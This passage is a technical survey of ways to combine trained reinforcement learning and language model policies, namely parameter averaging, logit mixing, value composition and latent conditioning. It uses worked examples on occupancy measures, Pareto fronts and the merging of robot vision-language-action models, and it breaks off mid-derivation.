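# Merging weights, mixing actions, composing values and conditioning on latent skills: which behaviours each can reach

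## Policies, behaviours and what it means to reach one

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation. A robot controller is a policy over motor commands, and a language model is a policy that gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) based on the text so far. A new reward normally requires a new training run, so a team that has worked with several rewards ends up with a library of policies, perhaps one chat model tuned for helpfulness and another for brevity.

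Someone may eventually want a behaviour that no existing policy shows, such as answers that are short but still mostly helpful. Retraining would provide it, but in *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) describe retraining as expensive, sometimes unstable, and necessary every time the reward changes. They ask whether the existing policies can be used to predict the outcome of training on a new reward. Four common methods produce new behaviour without a training run for each request: averaging the networks' parameters, mixing their probabilities, combining their estimates of future reward, and training one network that an extra input steers. These methods do not produce the same behaviours, even when they start from the same material. Comparing them requires an exact definition of a behaviour, which reinforcement learning theory provides.

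### States, actions and returns

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, the policy supplies an action, and the environment produces a reward and a next state, whose probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define the discounted return as the sum

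r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start.

The action value, usually written Q, is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. It is always defined for a particular policy, because the same action in the same state can have a high Q under a policy that follows it up well and a low Q under one that does not.

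In a language model, the state is the prompt plus every token generated so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only when the answer is complete.

### Behaviour as a share of time

Two policies can differ on paper and still act alike, for instance if they disagree only about a room that neither of them ever enters. It makes sense, then, to identify a behaviour by where the agent spends its time and what it does there. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write this occupancy measure as

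ω(s, a) = π(a | s) · (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · pₜ(s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability for action a in state s, and pₜ(s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at time t. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The expected return is the average reward, weighted by these shares, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function. The measure leaves out the order of events and how much one run differs from the next.

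A small example shows what the set of possible behaviours looks like. There are three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, where it can stay, go to B or go to C. Once in B or C it remains there. With γ = 0.9, the three deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state) have these shares:

| Action in A | Share in A | Share in B | Share in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
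| Go to B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go to C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

They form the corners of a triangle when plotted as points. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) has the same kind of picture for a three-state problem in which the agent can spend all its time in any one state. The triangle here is slightly smaller because the agent must spend its first step in A.

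Every point inside the triangle is also achievable. The agent can reach the point halfway between "stay" and "go to B", (0.55, 0.45, 0), by tossing a coin before the start to choose one of the two policies and following it for the whole run. It can also reach that point with a single memoryless policy. Milosevic and Scherf recover such a policy from any achievable occupancy measure by dividing the share of each state and action by the share of the state. In the example, "leave A for B" has a share of 0.05 (the average of 0 and 0.1) and A has a share of 0.55, so the policy leaves A with probability 1/11 at each step.

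Tossing a fair coin at every step does something quite different. The agent then soon leaves, and A's share falls to 0.18. So equal weights on two behaviours are not equal weights on two action probabilities. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give the conversion for two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. If b is the weight on the first behaviour, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the shares of time the two policies spend in that state, the probability of following the first policy there is

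α = b·ν₁ / (b·ν₁ + (1 − b)·ν₂)

The proof is for long-run averages, but the same arithmetic applies here. With b = 1/2, ν₁ = 1 and ν₂ = 0.1, the probability of staying is 10/11. When two policies differ in several states, raising a single mixing probability from 0 to 1 can trace a curve between the two behaviours instead of a straight line.

All this holds because, for each state, the share of time spent there must equal (1 − γ) times the probability of starting there, plus γ times the share that flows in from all states, including itself. These equations are linear, so any weighted average of solutions is also a solution. Together with the requirement that no share is negative, they define a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners, or vertices.

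Expected return is a linear function on the polytope, and the reward sets its direction. Such a function always reaches its maximum at a vertex, possibly tied with other points, so every reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. Conversely, every vertex is optimal for some reward. In the triangle, a reward of 1 for each step in C and 0 elsewhere makes the "go to C" corner the only optimum. An interior point like (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) is optimal only if the reward treats all three states alike, in which case every policy is optimal. Plain reward maximisation therefore cannot single out a blended behaviour, although people often want one.

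*Which* policies sit at the vertices depends on what one counts. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that for shares of states and actions together, the vertices are exactly the deterministic policies. One half of the argument is short. Suppose a deterministic policy's measure were an average of two others. Neither of those could put any weight on an action that the average never takes, so both would take the same actions and be the same measure after all. For shares of states alone, Eysenbach and colleagues point out that some deterministic policies miss the vertices. If B had a door back to A, a policy that walked back and forth forever would have shares of about 0.53 and 0.47, a point in the middle of an edge. (The skills that some methods learn without any reward do land on vertices.)

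A problem can have a great many deterministic policies. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) contains a two-step problem in which a first move leads to one of m states, each with a choice between a feature of 0 and a feature of 1. The probabilities of the m states are proportional to 1, 2, 4 and so on, so every pattern of choices gives a different expected total. Twenty states allow more than a million totals, and a library of three or four policies includes very few of them.

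Milosevic and Scherf stress that the map from a neural network's parameters to its occupancy measure is highly non-convex, so a straight line between two sets of parameters need not produce anything like a straight line between their behaviours. A network of limited size may also be unable to represent some policies, which Eysenbach and colleagues note can leave holes in the polytope or split it in two.

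### Several objectives and the Pareto front

With several rewards, a policy has one value per objective. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the outcomes of policies that no other policy dominates, where improving on one objective means doing worse on another.

Roijers and colleagues use an example adapted from White (1982) that has a single state and three actions, with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At γ = 0.9, the three deterministic policies that always repeat one action are worth (30, 0), (0, 30) and (10, 10). None dominates another, so all three are on the front when only these policies are compared. But a policy that chooses between the first two actions with equal probability is worth (15, 15), which beats (10, 10) in both objectives. Varying the probability reaches every point on the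 line from (30, 0) to (0, 30), whereas these three policies reach only its ends. Alternating between the first two actions also beats (10, 10), at about (15.8, 14.2), but it requires a policy that depends on the time step.

Luo and Pappas show that with randomised policies the Pareto front is a continuous surface made of flat pieces. Its corners are deterministic policies, and neighbouring corners differ in exactly one state. Randomising in that state produces every point on the edge between them. With K objectives, a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can reach any point on the front.

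Two good policies do not always mix well. If White's example had a fourth action with reward (2, 2), always taking it would be worth (20, 20). That would dominate the even mixture of the first two actions, which is still worth (15, 15), even though the two policies being mixed are both on the front. The safe mixtures are between neighbours on the front. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) gives a case where it is not evident from the corners alone which of them an edge of the front connects. The problem is worse for someone with a library of policies, since the neighbour they need may not be in it.

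Randomising is not always acceptable. Roijers and colleagues mention clinical treatment, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate or even unethical. *Divide and Conquer* (2024) lists safety, accountability and interpretability as reasons to prefer deterministic policies, whose front can bend inwards as it does at (10, 10). However, *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for a concave measure of welfare (one that favours balance between the objectives), some randomised policy is always at least as good as the best deterministic one. This fairness applies to expected values, so if the coin is tossed once, before the run, each run in White's example still ends at (30, 0) or (0, 30).

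### Staying close to a reference policy

Language models rarely train on reward alone. They start from a reference policy, and training adds a penalty for moving away from it, partly because a reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it has seen. The usual objective for a policy π is

expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 is the price of moving away. If nothing restricts which distributions π can be, there is exactly one best policy:

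π⋆(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

So the optimal probability of each output y is proportional to its reference probability times exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward of y. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all outputs, makes the probabilities add up to one. For a language model, this holds separately for each prompt.

If three possible answers have reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, their optimal probabilities at β = 1 are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.5 they are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. As β approaches zero, the probability of the highest-reward answer approaches 1, and when β is very large, the optimal policy is nearly the same as the reference policy. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

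Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the formula without any calculus. Substituting π⋆ into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π⋆)

Only the second term depends on π. It is never positive, so the best choice of π makes it zero, which happens only at π = π⋆. Dymetman also traces how separate communities kept finding the same formula, from control theory in the 2000s to language model fine-tuning.

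For positive β, the optimum is usually a blend, whereas plain reward maximisation gives a vertex. Solving the formula for the reward gives β(log π⋆(y) − log π₀(y)), up to a constant for each prompt. A specialist trained this way therefore encodes its reward, so we can build the optimum for a weighted sum of rewards from the specialists' probabilities.

There is a catch for text that a model writes token by token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* 

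(2025) sets out the step-by-step version, which replaces the reward in the exponent with a regularised value of the text so far. This value is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over continuations sampled from the reference policy. A rule that mixes next-token probabilities without looking ahead in this way in general only approximates the optimum over whole answers. The paper also states that an imperfect policy falls short of the optimum on the penalised objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy.

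### Reachable sets and three ways to lose a behaviour

The reachable set for a given library and method of combining it is every behaviour the method can produce from that library as its coefficients vary. This set is nearly always much smaller than the set of behaviours that some policy could achieve, and a behaviour can be unreachable in three ways.

The desired behaviour may lie outside the reachable set. If the library for the three-state example holds only "stay" and "go to B", no weighting of their action probabilities brings the agent to C. Reaching C requires a new specialist or a different method. For mixtures of language models, Hamidieh and colleagues compute a coverage score before generating any text and suggest training a new policy when the score is low.

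A behaviour can also be in the set when no known rule finds its coefficients. White's example shows this for the most natural rule, which weights the objectives by importance and maximises the sum. With weights w and 1 − w, the two extreme policies score 30w and 30(1 − w). At least one of these is always 15 or more, while (10, 10) always scores 10, so the rule never selects it, even for a user who wants balance and must have a deterministic policy. If randomisation is allowed, the rule still cannot single out a balanced policy, because every point on the line between the extremes ties at w = 0.5 and one end wins at any other weight. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves both points in general. Weighted sums cannot always find every Pareto-optimal deterministic policy, and with randomised policies they can find every Pareto-optimal policy but give poor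 control over which one is selected.

Averaging coefficients can be chosen by search when there is no rule for computing them. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) prove that, if their averaged networks cover the Pareto front, some set of coefficients is optimal for any weighted sum of the original rewards. The proof does not include a way to find those coefficients, so in practice they sample many sets, test each on validation data and keep the best. This requires few tests for two networks, where steps of 0.1 give 11 candidates, but the same spacing gives 1,001 candidates for five networks.

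The last kind of loss is in quality, where the combination does roughly the right thing but less well than a policy trained for the purpose. Rame and colleagues measured this on summarisation by comparing the front from averaging two networks with the front from many separate training runs, using the area between each front and an ideal point (smaller is better). Averaging was about 8% worse than retraining on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). The difference between a poor version of a behaviour and a behaviour outside the set is a matter of degree, and where to draw the line depends on how much loss the user will accept.

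### What the four routes need

Weight interpolation builds a new network by taking a weighted average of the trained networks' parameters. It requires access to those parameters, a common architecture and, as Rame and colleagues stress, a shared pretrained starting point.

Mixing probabilities leaves the networks unchanged and combines their outputs at every step. The version that Hamidieh and colleagues use needs only the next-token scores of the specialists and the reference policy, but every model with a nonzero weight has to run.

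Combining values means choosing actions by the return each policy would get after taking them, which requires action values for the new reward. Successor features, the expected discounted sums of chosen reward features under a policy, can supply these values. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) shows how one multiplication gives a policy's value for any reward that is a weighted sum of those features.

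Conditioning on a latent code requires the most preparation, because someone has to train a single network with an extra input that selects among its behaviours. After that, a new behaviour needs only a new input. The code may represent a skill the network learned without any reward, or a user's priorities, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026), which trains one policy to cover the whole Pareto front.

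## Averaging the parameters of trained policies

Weight interpolation produces a single network of the usual size, so the result costs no more to run than one specialist. From specialists with parameters θ₁ to θₙ, it builds

θ(λ) = λ₁·θ₁ + λ₂·θ₂ + … + λₙ·θₙ

The coefficients λᵢ sum to one and normally lie between 0 and 1. With two specialists, changing the coefficients moves the new network along a straight line in parameter space.

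The averaged policy's behaviour usually follows a curve, because a network multiplies parameters by one another and passes the results through nonlinear functions. A minimal example is a network with two parameters, u and v, that outputs their product. Suppose this output is the logit for the first of two actions, the score that the network converts into a probability. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both output 4, so both policies choose the first action 98% of the time. Their average, (0, 0), outputs 0 and chooses each action half the time. An average can also overshoot. The settings (2, 2) and (4, 1) both output 4, but their average, (3, 1.5), outputs 4.5.

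For this network, the output at θ(λ) differs from the average of the two outputs by exactly

−λ(1 − λ)·(u₁ − u₂)·(v₁ − v₂)

where λ is the coefficient of the first specialist. The gap is a product of two differences, so it shrinks quickly as the specialists get closer. For (2.1, 2) and (2, 2.1) it is only 0.0025 at the midpoint, on an output of 4.2.

### When the line between two networks is safe

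Researchers measure the damage with a loss barrier. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds the weighted average of the losses at its ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. In the example above, if the target output is 4 and the loss is squared error, the loss is 0 at both ends and 16 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 16.

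Two networks trained separately from random starting points usually have a high loss barrier between them. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) traces the standard remedy to Frankle and colleagues (2020), who trained one network briefly, copied it, and continued training the copies on the same data in different orders. If the shared phase was long enough, loss stayed low along the whole line between the final networks. Fine-tuned models share a very long first phase, pretraining, and differ only by a comparatively small update.

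The reason the shared phase helps is less clear. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, repeated the experiment with a small image classifier. The barrier disappeared at about the time the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters stabilised. Pretraining on another set of images lowered the barrier substantially and made the derivatives more stable in most layers, but less stable in the normalisation layers. They conclude that stable derivatives only partly explain the effect.

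A shared starting point does not guarantee that interpolated models will perform well. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) interpolated between language models trained from one base model with different losses, and measured the loss on correct answers to school maths problems. Between some pairs, this loss changed steadily from one end to the other. Between a model trained with a loss called RIFT and one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it rose sharply past the midpoint, from 3.82 to 7.06 and then 8.64. Some of that rise may come from the way the loss was measured, because the test scores an answer given immediately after the question, while the DPO model normally writes out long reasoning first.

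Connectivity also depends on the metric. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) merged a fine-tuned reward model for images with the pretrained model it started from. Accuracy at predicting human preferences stayed above the straight line between the two models' scores, but accuracy on tests of visual understanding fell below it.

Averaging networks with no shared starting point can fail partly because their hidden units may be in different orders. For example, one network's first hidden unit reads input a, its second reads input b, and it outputs the first minus the second. Another network also computes a − b, but with the two units and their output weights swapped. In their average, both units read (a + b)/2 and both output weights are zero, so the output is always zero. Permutation alignment fully repairs this case by reordering one network's units to match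 the other's before averaging. It cannot repair the pair (2, 2) and (−2, −2), because each network has only one hidden unit and the mismatch is in the signs.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have many mismatches of this second kind. Their attention layers multiply a query matrix by a key matrix to determine how much each token draws on the others, so an invertible change to the query matrix does not affect behaviour if a matching change to the key matrix undoes it. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, therefore align networks using a wider family of transformations. They report paths with low or zero barriers between pairs of independently trained vision transformers and pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026)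 extends this work to larger public models.

Tran and colleagues got more mixed results. When only the first attention layer differed between two networks, their alignment method cut the barrier to about 7–12% of its original height. When they re-initialised and retrained whole networks, they found connectivity on small datasets but not on large ones such as ImageNet and WikiText-103. As they point out, nobody can yet certify that a given alignment is the best one, so a low-loss line may exist even when the search fails to find it. For now, a common pretrained checkpoint is a much safer basis for merging than alignment.

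### Rewarded soups

Most early work on weight averaging combined networks trained for the same goal. In 2023 Rame and colleagues applied it to policies trained on different rewards, under the name rewarded soups. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained network per reward, interpolate the resulting parameters, and choose the coefficients by the search described earlier. The method rests on two working hypotheses. Under the first, every reward Rₖ satisfies

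Rₖ(θ(λ)) ≥ λ₁·Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙ·Rₖ(θₙ)

This first hypothesis is linear mode connectivity restated for several rewards. It is a modest requirement, since a merged policy could meet it and still be far worse than a retrained one. The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the interpolated networks cover the whole Pareto front. The true front is unknown for large networks, so Rame and colleagues compare the interpolated networks with networks trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards.

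For summarisation, two copies of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, were trained, one for completeness and the other for faithfulness to the source. On a plot of the two rewards, the merged networks lay above the straight line between these specialists, as the first hypothesis requires, and their front passed through the point reached by training on the average of the two rewards. Over the whole front, merging came close to retraining, with the small differences in area reported earlier. The effect persisted when fine-tuning lasted twice as long.

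The locomotion test used a simulated humanoid whose reward was its speed minus α times the sum of its squared actions. A risky specialist was trained with α = 0 and a cautious one with α = 1. Merging again beat the straight line, but a policy trained directly at α = 0.5 was slightly better than any policy on the merged front.

*LEMUR* (2026) had less success with a simulated running robot called MO-Cheetah. Its two policies learned from teachers with fairly similar priorities, one weighting the two objectives 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Both policies started from the same initial parameters, yet no interpolation gave an adequate compromise. The likely difference is pretraining, because copies of an untrained network still have their whole early phase ahead of them, and that is when runs drift apart. (Merging robot policies has problems of its own, which the next section takes up.)

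Rame and colleagues also found limits to merging in their own experiments. In image generation, merging worked well for two aesthetic rewards but did worse than retraining once they added a reward for avoiding unsafe images. This reward tended to be higher for poor-quality pictures. In image captioning, they improved the merged front by including a network trained on the average of the two rewards, so interpolating between the specialists alone had not covered the true front.

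### The theory behind the soups

The theoretical case assumes that each reward falls off as a quadratic function around its specialist. In the simplest version, the fall is equally steep in every direction:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ·‖θ − θᵢ‖²

If a user gives the rewards weights μᵢ, setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero shows that the best parameters are an average of the specialists' parameters, with coefficients proportional to μᵢ·ηᵢ. These parameters are therefore always in the interpolated set, but the coefficients may differ from the user's weights. For example, if the weights are equal and the second reward is three times as steep as the first, the right coefficients are 1/4 and 3/4.

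In a more realistic version, the steepness also varies from one parameter to another, so each parameter has its own best coefficient, but the soup must use the same one for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any parameter, and suppose each specialist beats the other by the same amount Δ on its own reward. For a user who weights the two rewards equally, their formula gives a loss of zero when M is 1, at most 3% of Δ when M is 2, and at most 17% when M is 10.

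This explains why similar rewards merge well and antagonistic ones do not. But the theory assumes a quadratic reward with a single peak, which has no barriers, so it presupposes the connectivity it would ideally explain. That assumption is plausible only when the specialists are close together.

### Optima outside the interpolated set

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that the second hypothesis can fail for policies trained with the usual KL penalty, and for most similar penalties. The proof of its Theorem 2 uses a counterexample with three possible answers, each with a reference probability of 1/3, and three rewards, where reward i is 1 for answer i and 0 for the others. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy for reward i has a logit of 1 for answer i and 0 for the rest.

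Each specialist is a two-layer network. In specialist i, only hidden unit i is active. It has a first-layer weight of 1 and connects to answer i with a second-layer weight of 1. Merging multiplies both weights by the coefficient λᵢ, so the merged logits are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃².

A user might weight the rewards 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The optimal logits are then t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t is arbitrary because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the policy. The interpolation coefficients would have to be the square roots of these logits. Even at t = 0, the smallest value for which all three roots are real, the roots sum to 1.39. The coefficients must sum to 1, so no interpolation gives the optimal policy.

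In this example, however, the merged policy scores only about 0.005 below the best possible value of 0.37 on the penalised objective. Using the user's own weights as coefficients gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.30 and 0.42, while the optimum is 0.23, 0.32 and 0.45. This loss comes entirely from requiring the coefficients to sum to one, since coefficients of 0, 0.58 and 0.82 would give the optimum exactly. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it is no reason to expect large losses in practice.

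Their other argument uses a symmetry of attention. Reversing the signs of both the query and the key matrix leaves their product unchanged. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of T5-large, an older language model, one for relevance and one for factuality. Merging the models' parameters and mixing their logits gave comparable results. They then reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model, which did not affect its behaviour. Mixing logits worked as before, but merging did noticeably worse. Tran and colleagues prove that rotary position encodings, which most recent language models use to represent word order, remove many of attention's symmetries but preserve the sign flip.

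Two libraries whose policies act identically on every input can therefore have different reachable sets under weight interpolation. This cannot happen with methods that use only the policies' outputs. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to flip the signs of a whole matrix, so the argument doesn't predict how merging will perform on real specialists.

### When averaging parameters equals averaging logits

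In two cases the internal details stop mattering, and averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging logits.

Shi and colleagues point out the simpler case, in which the specialists differ only in a linear last layer. All of them then compute the same internal features h(x) for an input x, and specialist i has logits Wᵢ·h(x). Merging gives

(λ₁·W₁ + … + λₙ·Wₙ)·h(x) = λ₁·W₁·h(x) + … + λₙ·Wₙ·h(x)

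The right-hand side is the weighted average of the specialists' logits. The equality is exact, however far apart the last layers are.

Averages also coincide when the network is effectively linear in its parameters, even if every layer has changed. Write z(x, θ) for the logits, θ₀ for the shared starting parameters and J(x) for the derivatives of the logits at θ₀. Linearity means that

z(x, θ) = z(x, θ₀) + J(x)·(θ − θ₀)

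Because the coefficients sum to one, θ(λ) − θ₀ is the weighted average of the specialists' updates θᵢ − θ₀. Substituting this into the equation gives z(x, θ(λ)) = λ₁·z(x, θ₁) + … + λₙ·z(x, θₙ). Jeffares and colleagues show that this result still holds if the derivatives change early in training, provided they stop changing before the runs separate. For networks that are only approximately linear, Rame and colleagues prove that the error shrinks with the square of the distance between the specialists, as in the two-parameter example.

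Averaging logits multiplies probabilities, so in both cases the merged policy is a geometric mixture of the specialists. The simplest coefficients are the user's own weights on the rewards. Under a KL penalty, the logarithm of the optimal policy is linear in the reward, up to a constant, so averaging the logits of optimal specialists with these coefficients gives the optimal policy for that user. For answers of many tokens this is only approximate, as it is for any mixing method that does not account for later tokens.

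Real networks are not fully linear. In captioning experiments, Rame and colleagues found that averaging two networks' predictions did better than averaging their parameters, but required twice as much computation to run.

### Training specialists that merge well

If ordinary specialists merge imperfectly, one remedy is to train different ones. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, motivate this with two quadratic rewards over a pair of parameters:

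r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialists are at the two peaks, (1, 1) and (3, −1). Xie and colleagues compare them with two "backbone" models trained on blends of the rewards, one weighted 0.6 to 0.4 and the other 0.4 to 0.6. The results below are for a user who weights the rewards equally.

| Network | Parameters (x, y) | Average of r₁ and r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average of the specialists | (2, 0) | −3.50 |
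| Best average of the specialists | (2.43, −0.43) | −2.86 |
| Equal average of the backbones | (2, −0.58) | −2.60 |
| True optimum | (2, −0.6) | −2.60 |

About 70% of the plain soup's shortfall comes from using the wrong coefficients, and a search over coefficients would remove that part. No choice of coefficients would remove the rest, because the optimum is not on the line between the specialists. The backbones do better because they are closer to the optimum, so the line between them cannot be as far from it.

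A separate coefficient for each parameter would also solve the problem here, since 0.5 for x and 0.8 for y give the optimum exactly. This is impractical for billions of parameters, but *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) takes a coarser approach, using learned components to choose coefficients for each layer based on the prompt.

Bone Soups has a simple rule for choosing its coefficients. Each backbone gives a share s of its reward to a main objective and divides the remainder equally among the others. The coefficients are those that make the blend of backbone rewards match the user's weights. For two objectives, *Merge and Guide* (2025) writes the first coefficient as

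λ = (s + μ − 1) / (2s − 1)

where μ is the user's weight on the first objective. With s = 0.7, a user who wants 0.6 of the first objective gets coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25. One who wants only the first objective gets 1.75 and −0.75, which lies outside the segment between the backbones.

Such extreme users can do worse than they would with the plain soup. In the quadratic example, where s is 0.6, a user who cares only about r₁ gets coefficients of 3 and −2. These give about (1, 0.06), far from the peak at (1, 1), which the plain soup would reach exactly by using the first specialist.

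Xie and colleagues tested Bone Soups on question answering with T5-large, and on an assistant task and Reddit summaries with Llama-2 7B. They chose s from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 using short training runs, and measured the area under each front, where larger is better. Bone Soups beat rewarded soups on all six pairs of objectives. The area rose from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality against relevance, from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for faithfulness against general preference in summaries. The rule for the coefficients matters, because applying the user's weights directly to the backbones did worse than rewarded soups on one of the three question-answering pairs and only slightly better on the other two. Bone Soups also moves its merged networks further from the starting model, by a factor tuned on validation data, which ordinary rewarded soups does not do.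 Some of the gain may come from this step.

### Coefficients far outside the range

Merging coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1 can be useful. In captioning, Rame and colleagues found that a negative coefficient could be used to lower a reward deliberately. Such coefficients are also risky, because they can widen the gap between merging and averaging outputs. In the two-parameter network, this gap is proportional to λ(1 − λ), whose size is at most 0.25 inside the range but 20 at λ = 5. When Shi and colleagues merged a model tuned for helpfulness with one tuned for safety, using coefficients of 5 and −4, the result repeated one word over and over. Mixing the logits with the same weights still produced fluent text.

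Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, addresses this by training the linear approximation itself. The starting parameters θ₀ stay frozen, and the model's output is its original output plus J(x) times a trainable update. Each objective gets its own update, and a user adds them to the starting model with any strengths λ₁ and λ₂. As long as the model runs in this linear form, its logits are

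z₀ + λ₁·(z₁ − z₀) + λ₂·(z₂ − z₀)

where z₀, z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the starting model and the two specialists. The formula holds for strengths of any size. In effect the method mixes logits, with a weight of 1 − λ₁ − λ₂ on the starting model.

Erdogan tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with one update for helpfulness and one for verbosity, each trained by DPO on 6,000 pairs of answers. For comparison, Erdogan also trained for the same objectives in the ordinary way and added up the parameter changes. One set of tests varied the strengths of the two updates between 0 and 1, keeping their sum at 1. Another held helpfulness at 1 and raised verbosity in steps from 0 to 5.

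On 100 test prompts, the tangent-space models were more helpful at similar or lower verbosity along almost the whole front. The difference was clearest at the largest strengths, where the tangent-space models changed smoothly while the ordinary merges jumped or lost much of their helpfulness. The ordinary merges reached lower verbosity than the tangent-space models, but only with very low helpfulness. These results are early evidence from one small model and 100 prompts. Tangent-space training took about 3.5 hours per objective on one GPU, compared with 2.5 hours for ordinary DPO.

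## Merging robot policies

A robot that closes its gripper too early often fails the whole task, whereas a language model can write one clumsy sentence and still produce a useful summary. The robot's mistake also changes what its cameras show next, so the policy may soon face situations that its training never covered. Even without that effect, small losses of reliability compound. If a task takes 20 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot completes 82% of its attempts. At 95% per movement, it completes only 36%.

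Merging also usually has a different purpose in robotics. A rewarded soup blends specialists that do the same task with different priorities, and its user wants a compromise between those priorities. Robotics researchers mostly want one network that keeps several skills, such as opening a drawer and closing a fridge, and performs the right one on request. Any influence of the fridge specialist on the drawer task is then an error.

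### From robot fleets to vision-language-action models

*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of the idea for fleets of robots that record far more data than they can send to a central server. Each robot trains on its own data and sends only its network's parameters. The policies were recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one time step to the next. Reordering the hidden units of a recurrent network preserves its behaviour only if the connections between time steps are reordered in the same way as those within a step. The method averages all the networks into a common reference, uses each robot's own data to find the order of hidden units that best fits its network to that reference, and repeats.

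Merging repeatedly during training produced a single policy for all 50 of Meta-World's simulated manipulation tasks. Performance declined gradually as merges became less frequent, and it did not exceed that of one policy trained on all the data.

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which extend a large pretrained model of images and text to output motor commands. Merging these policies can fail completely even when they share pretraining. *MergeVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested merging on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, with one specialist for each of four groups of ten tasks. The specialists succeeded in 76.5% of attempts on average when built on a model called OpenVLA, and in 98.5% when built on VLA-Adapter. In both cases, adding the specialists' parameter changes to the starting model produced a policy with 0% success on every group.

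They found two causes. First, about 75% of the parameters, by one measure, were useful to only one group of tasks, so each specialist's changes mostly disturbed the others. For OpenVLA, masks that switched off the merged changes unsuited to the current task raised success from 0% to 62.4%. The same masks did not help VLA-Adapter because of the second cause, which is that its action module, the part that turns internal features into movements, starts from random parameters. Without common pretraining to keep them close, the specialists' action modules grew apart, and they differed most in their final layers.

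Fu and colleagues therefore redesigned the action module and left its last block unmerged. At the start of each episode, their system uses the first observation to choose a mask and a last block. It reached 90.2%, compared with 96.7% for the separate specialists, but it still uses only one specialist's last block at a time.

### PolicyWeave and the action interface

Much the same group later looked for a way to merge such policies without redesigning them. In *Train Together or Merge Later?*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to what they call the action interface. It consists of normalisation statistics, which rescale physical commands to a standard range; an encoder, which converts actions into the network's internal representation; and a decoder, which converts them back. The model needs an encoder because it produces actions by refining a noisy draft. Fine-tuning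 can change the interface and the hidden layers in ways that cancel out, and averaging then breaks the cancellation.

A linear policy with two parameters shows how. Expert t multiplies its input z by a hidden coefficient hₜ and an interface coefficient dₜ, so its action is dₜ·hₜ·z. With K experts, and with d̄ and h̄ for the average coefficients, the merged policy's action differs from the experts' average action by

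−(1/K) · Σₜ (dₜ − d̄)·(hₜ − h̄) · z

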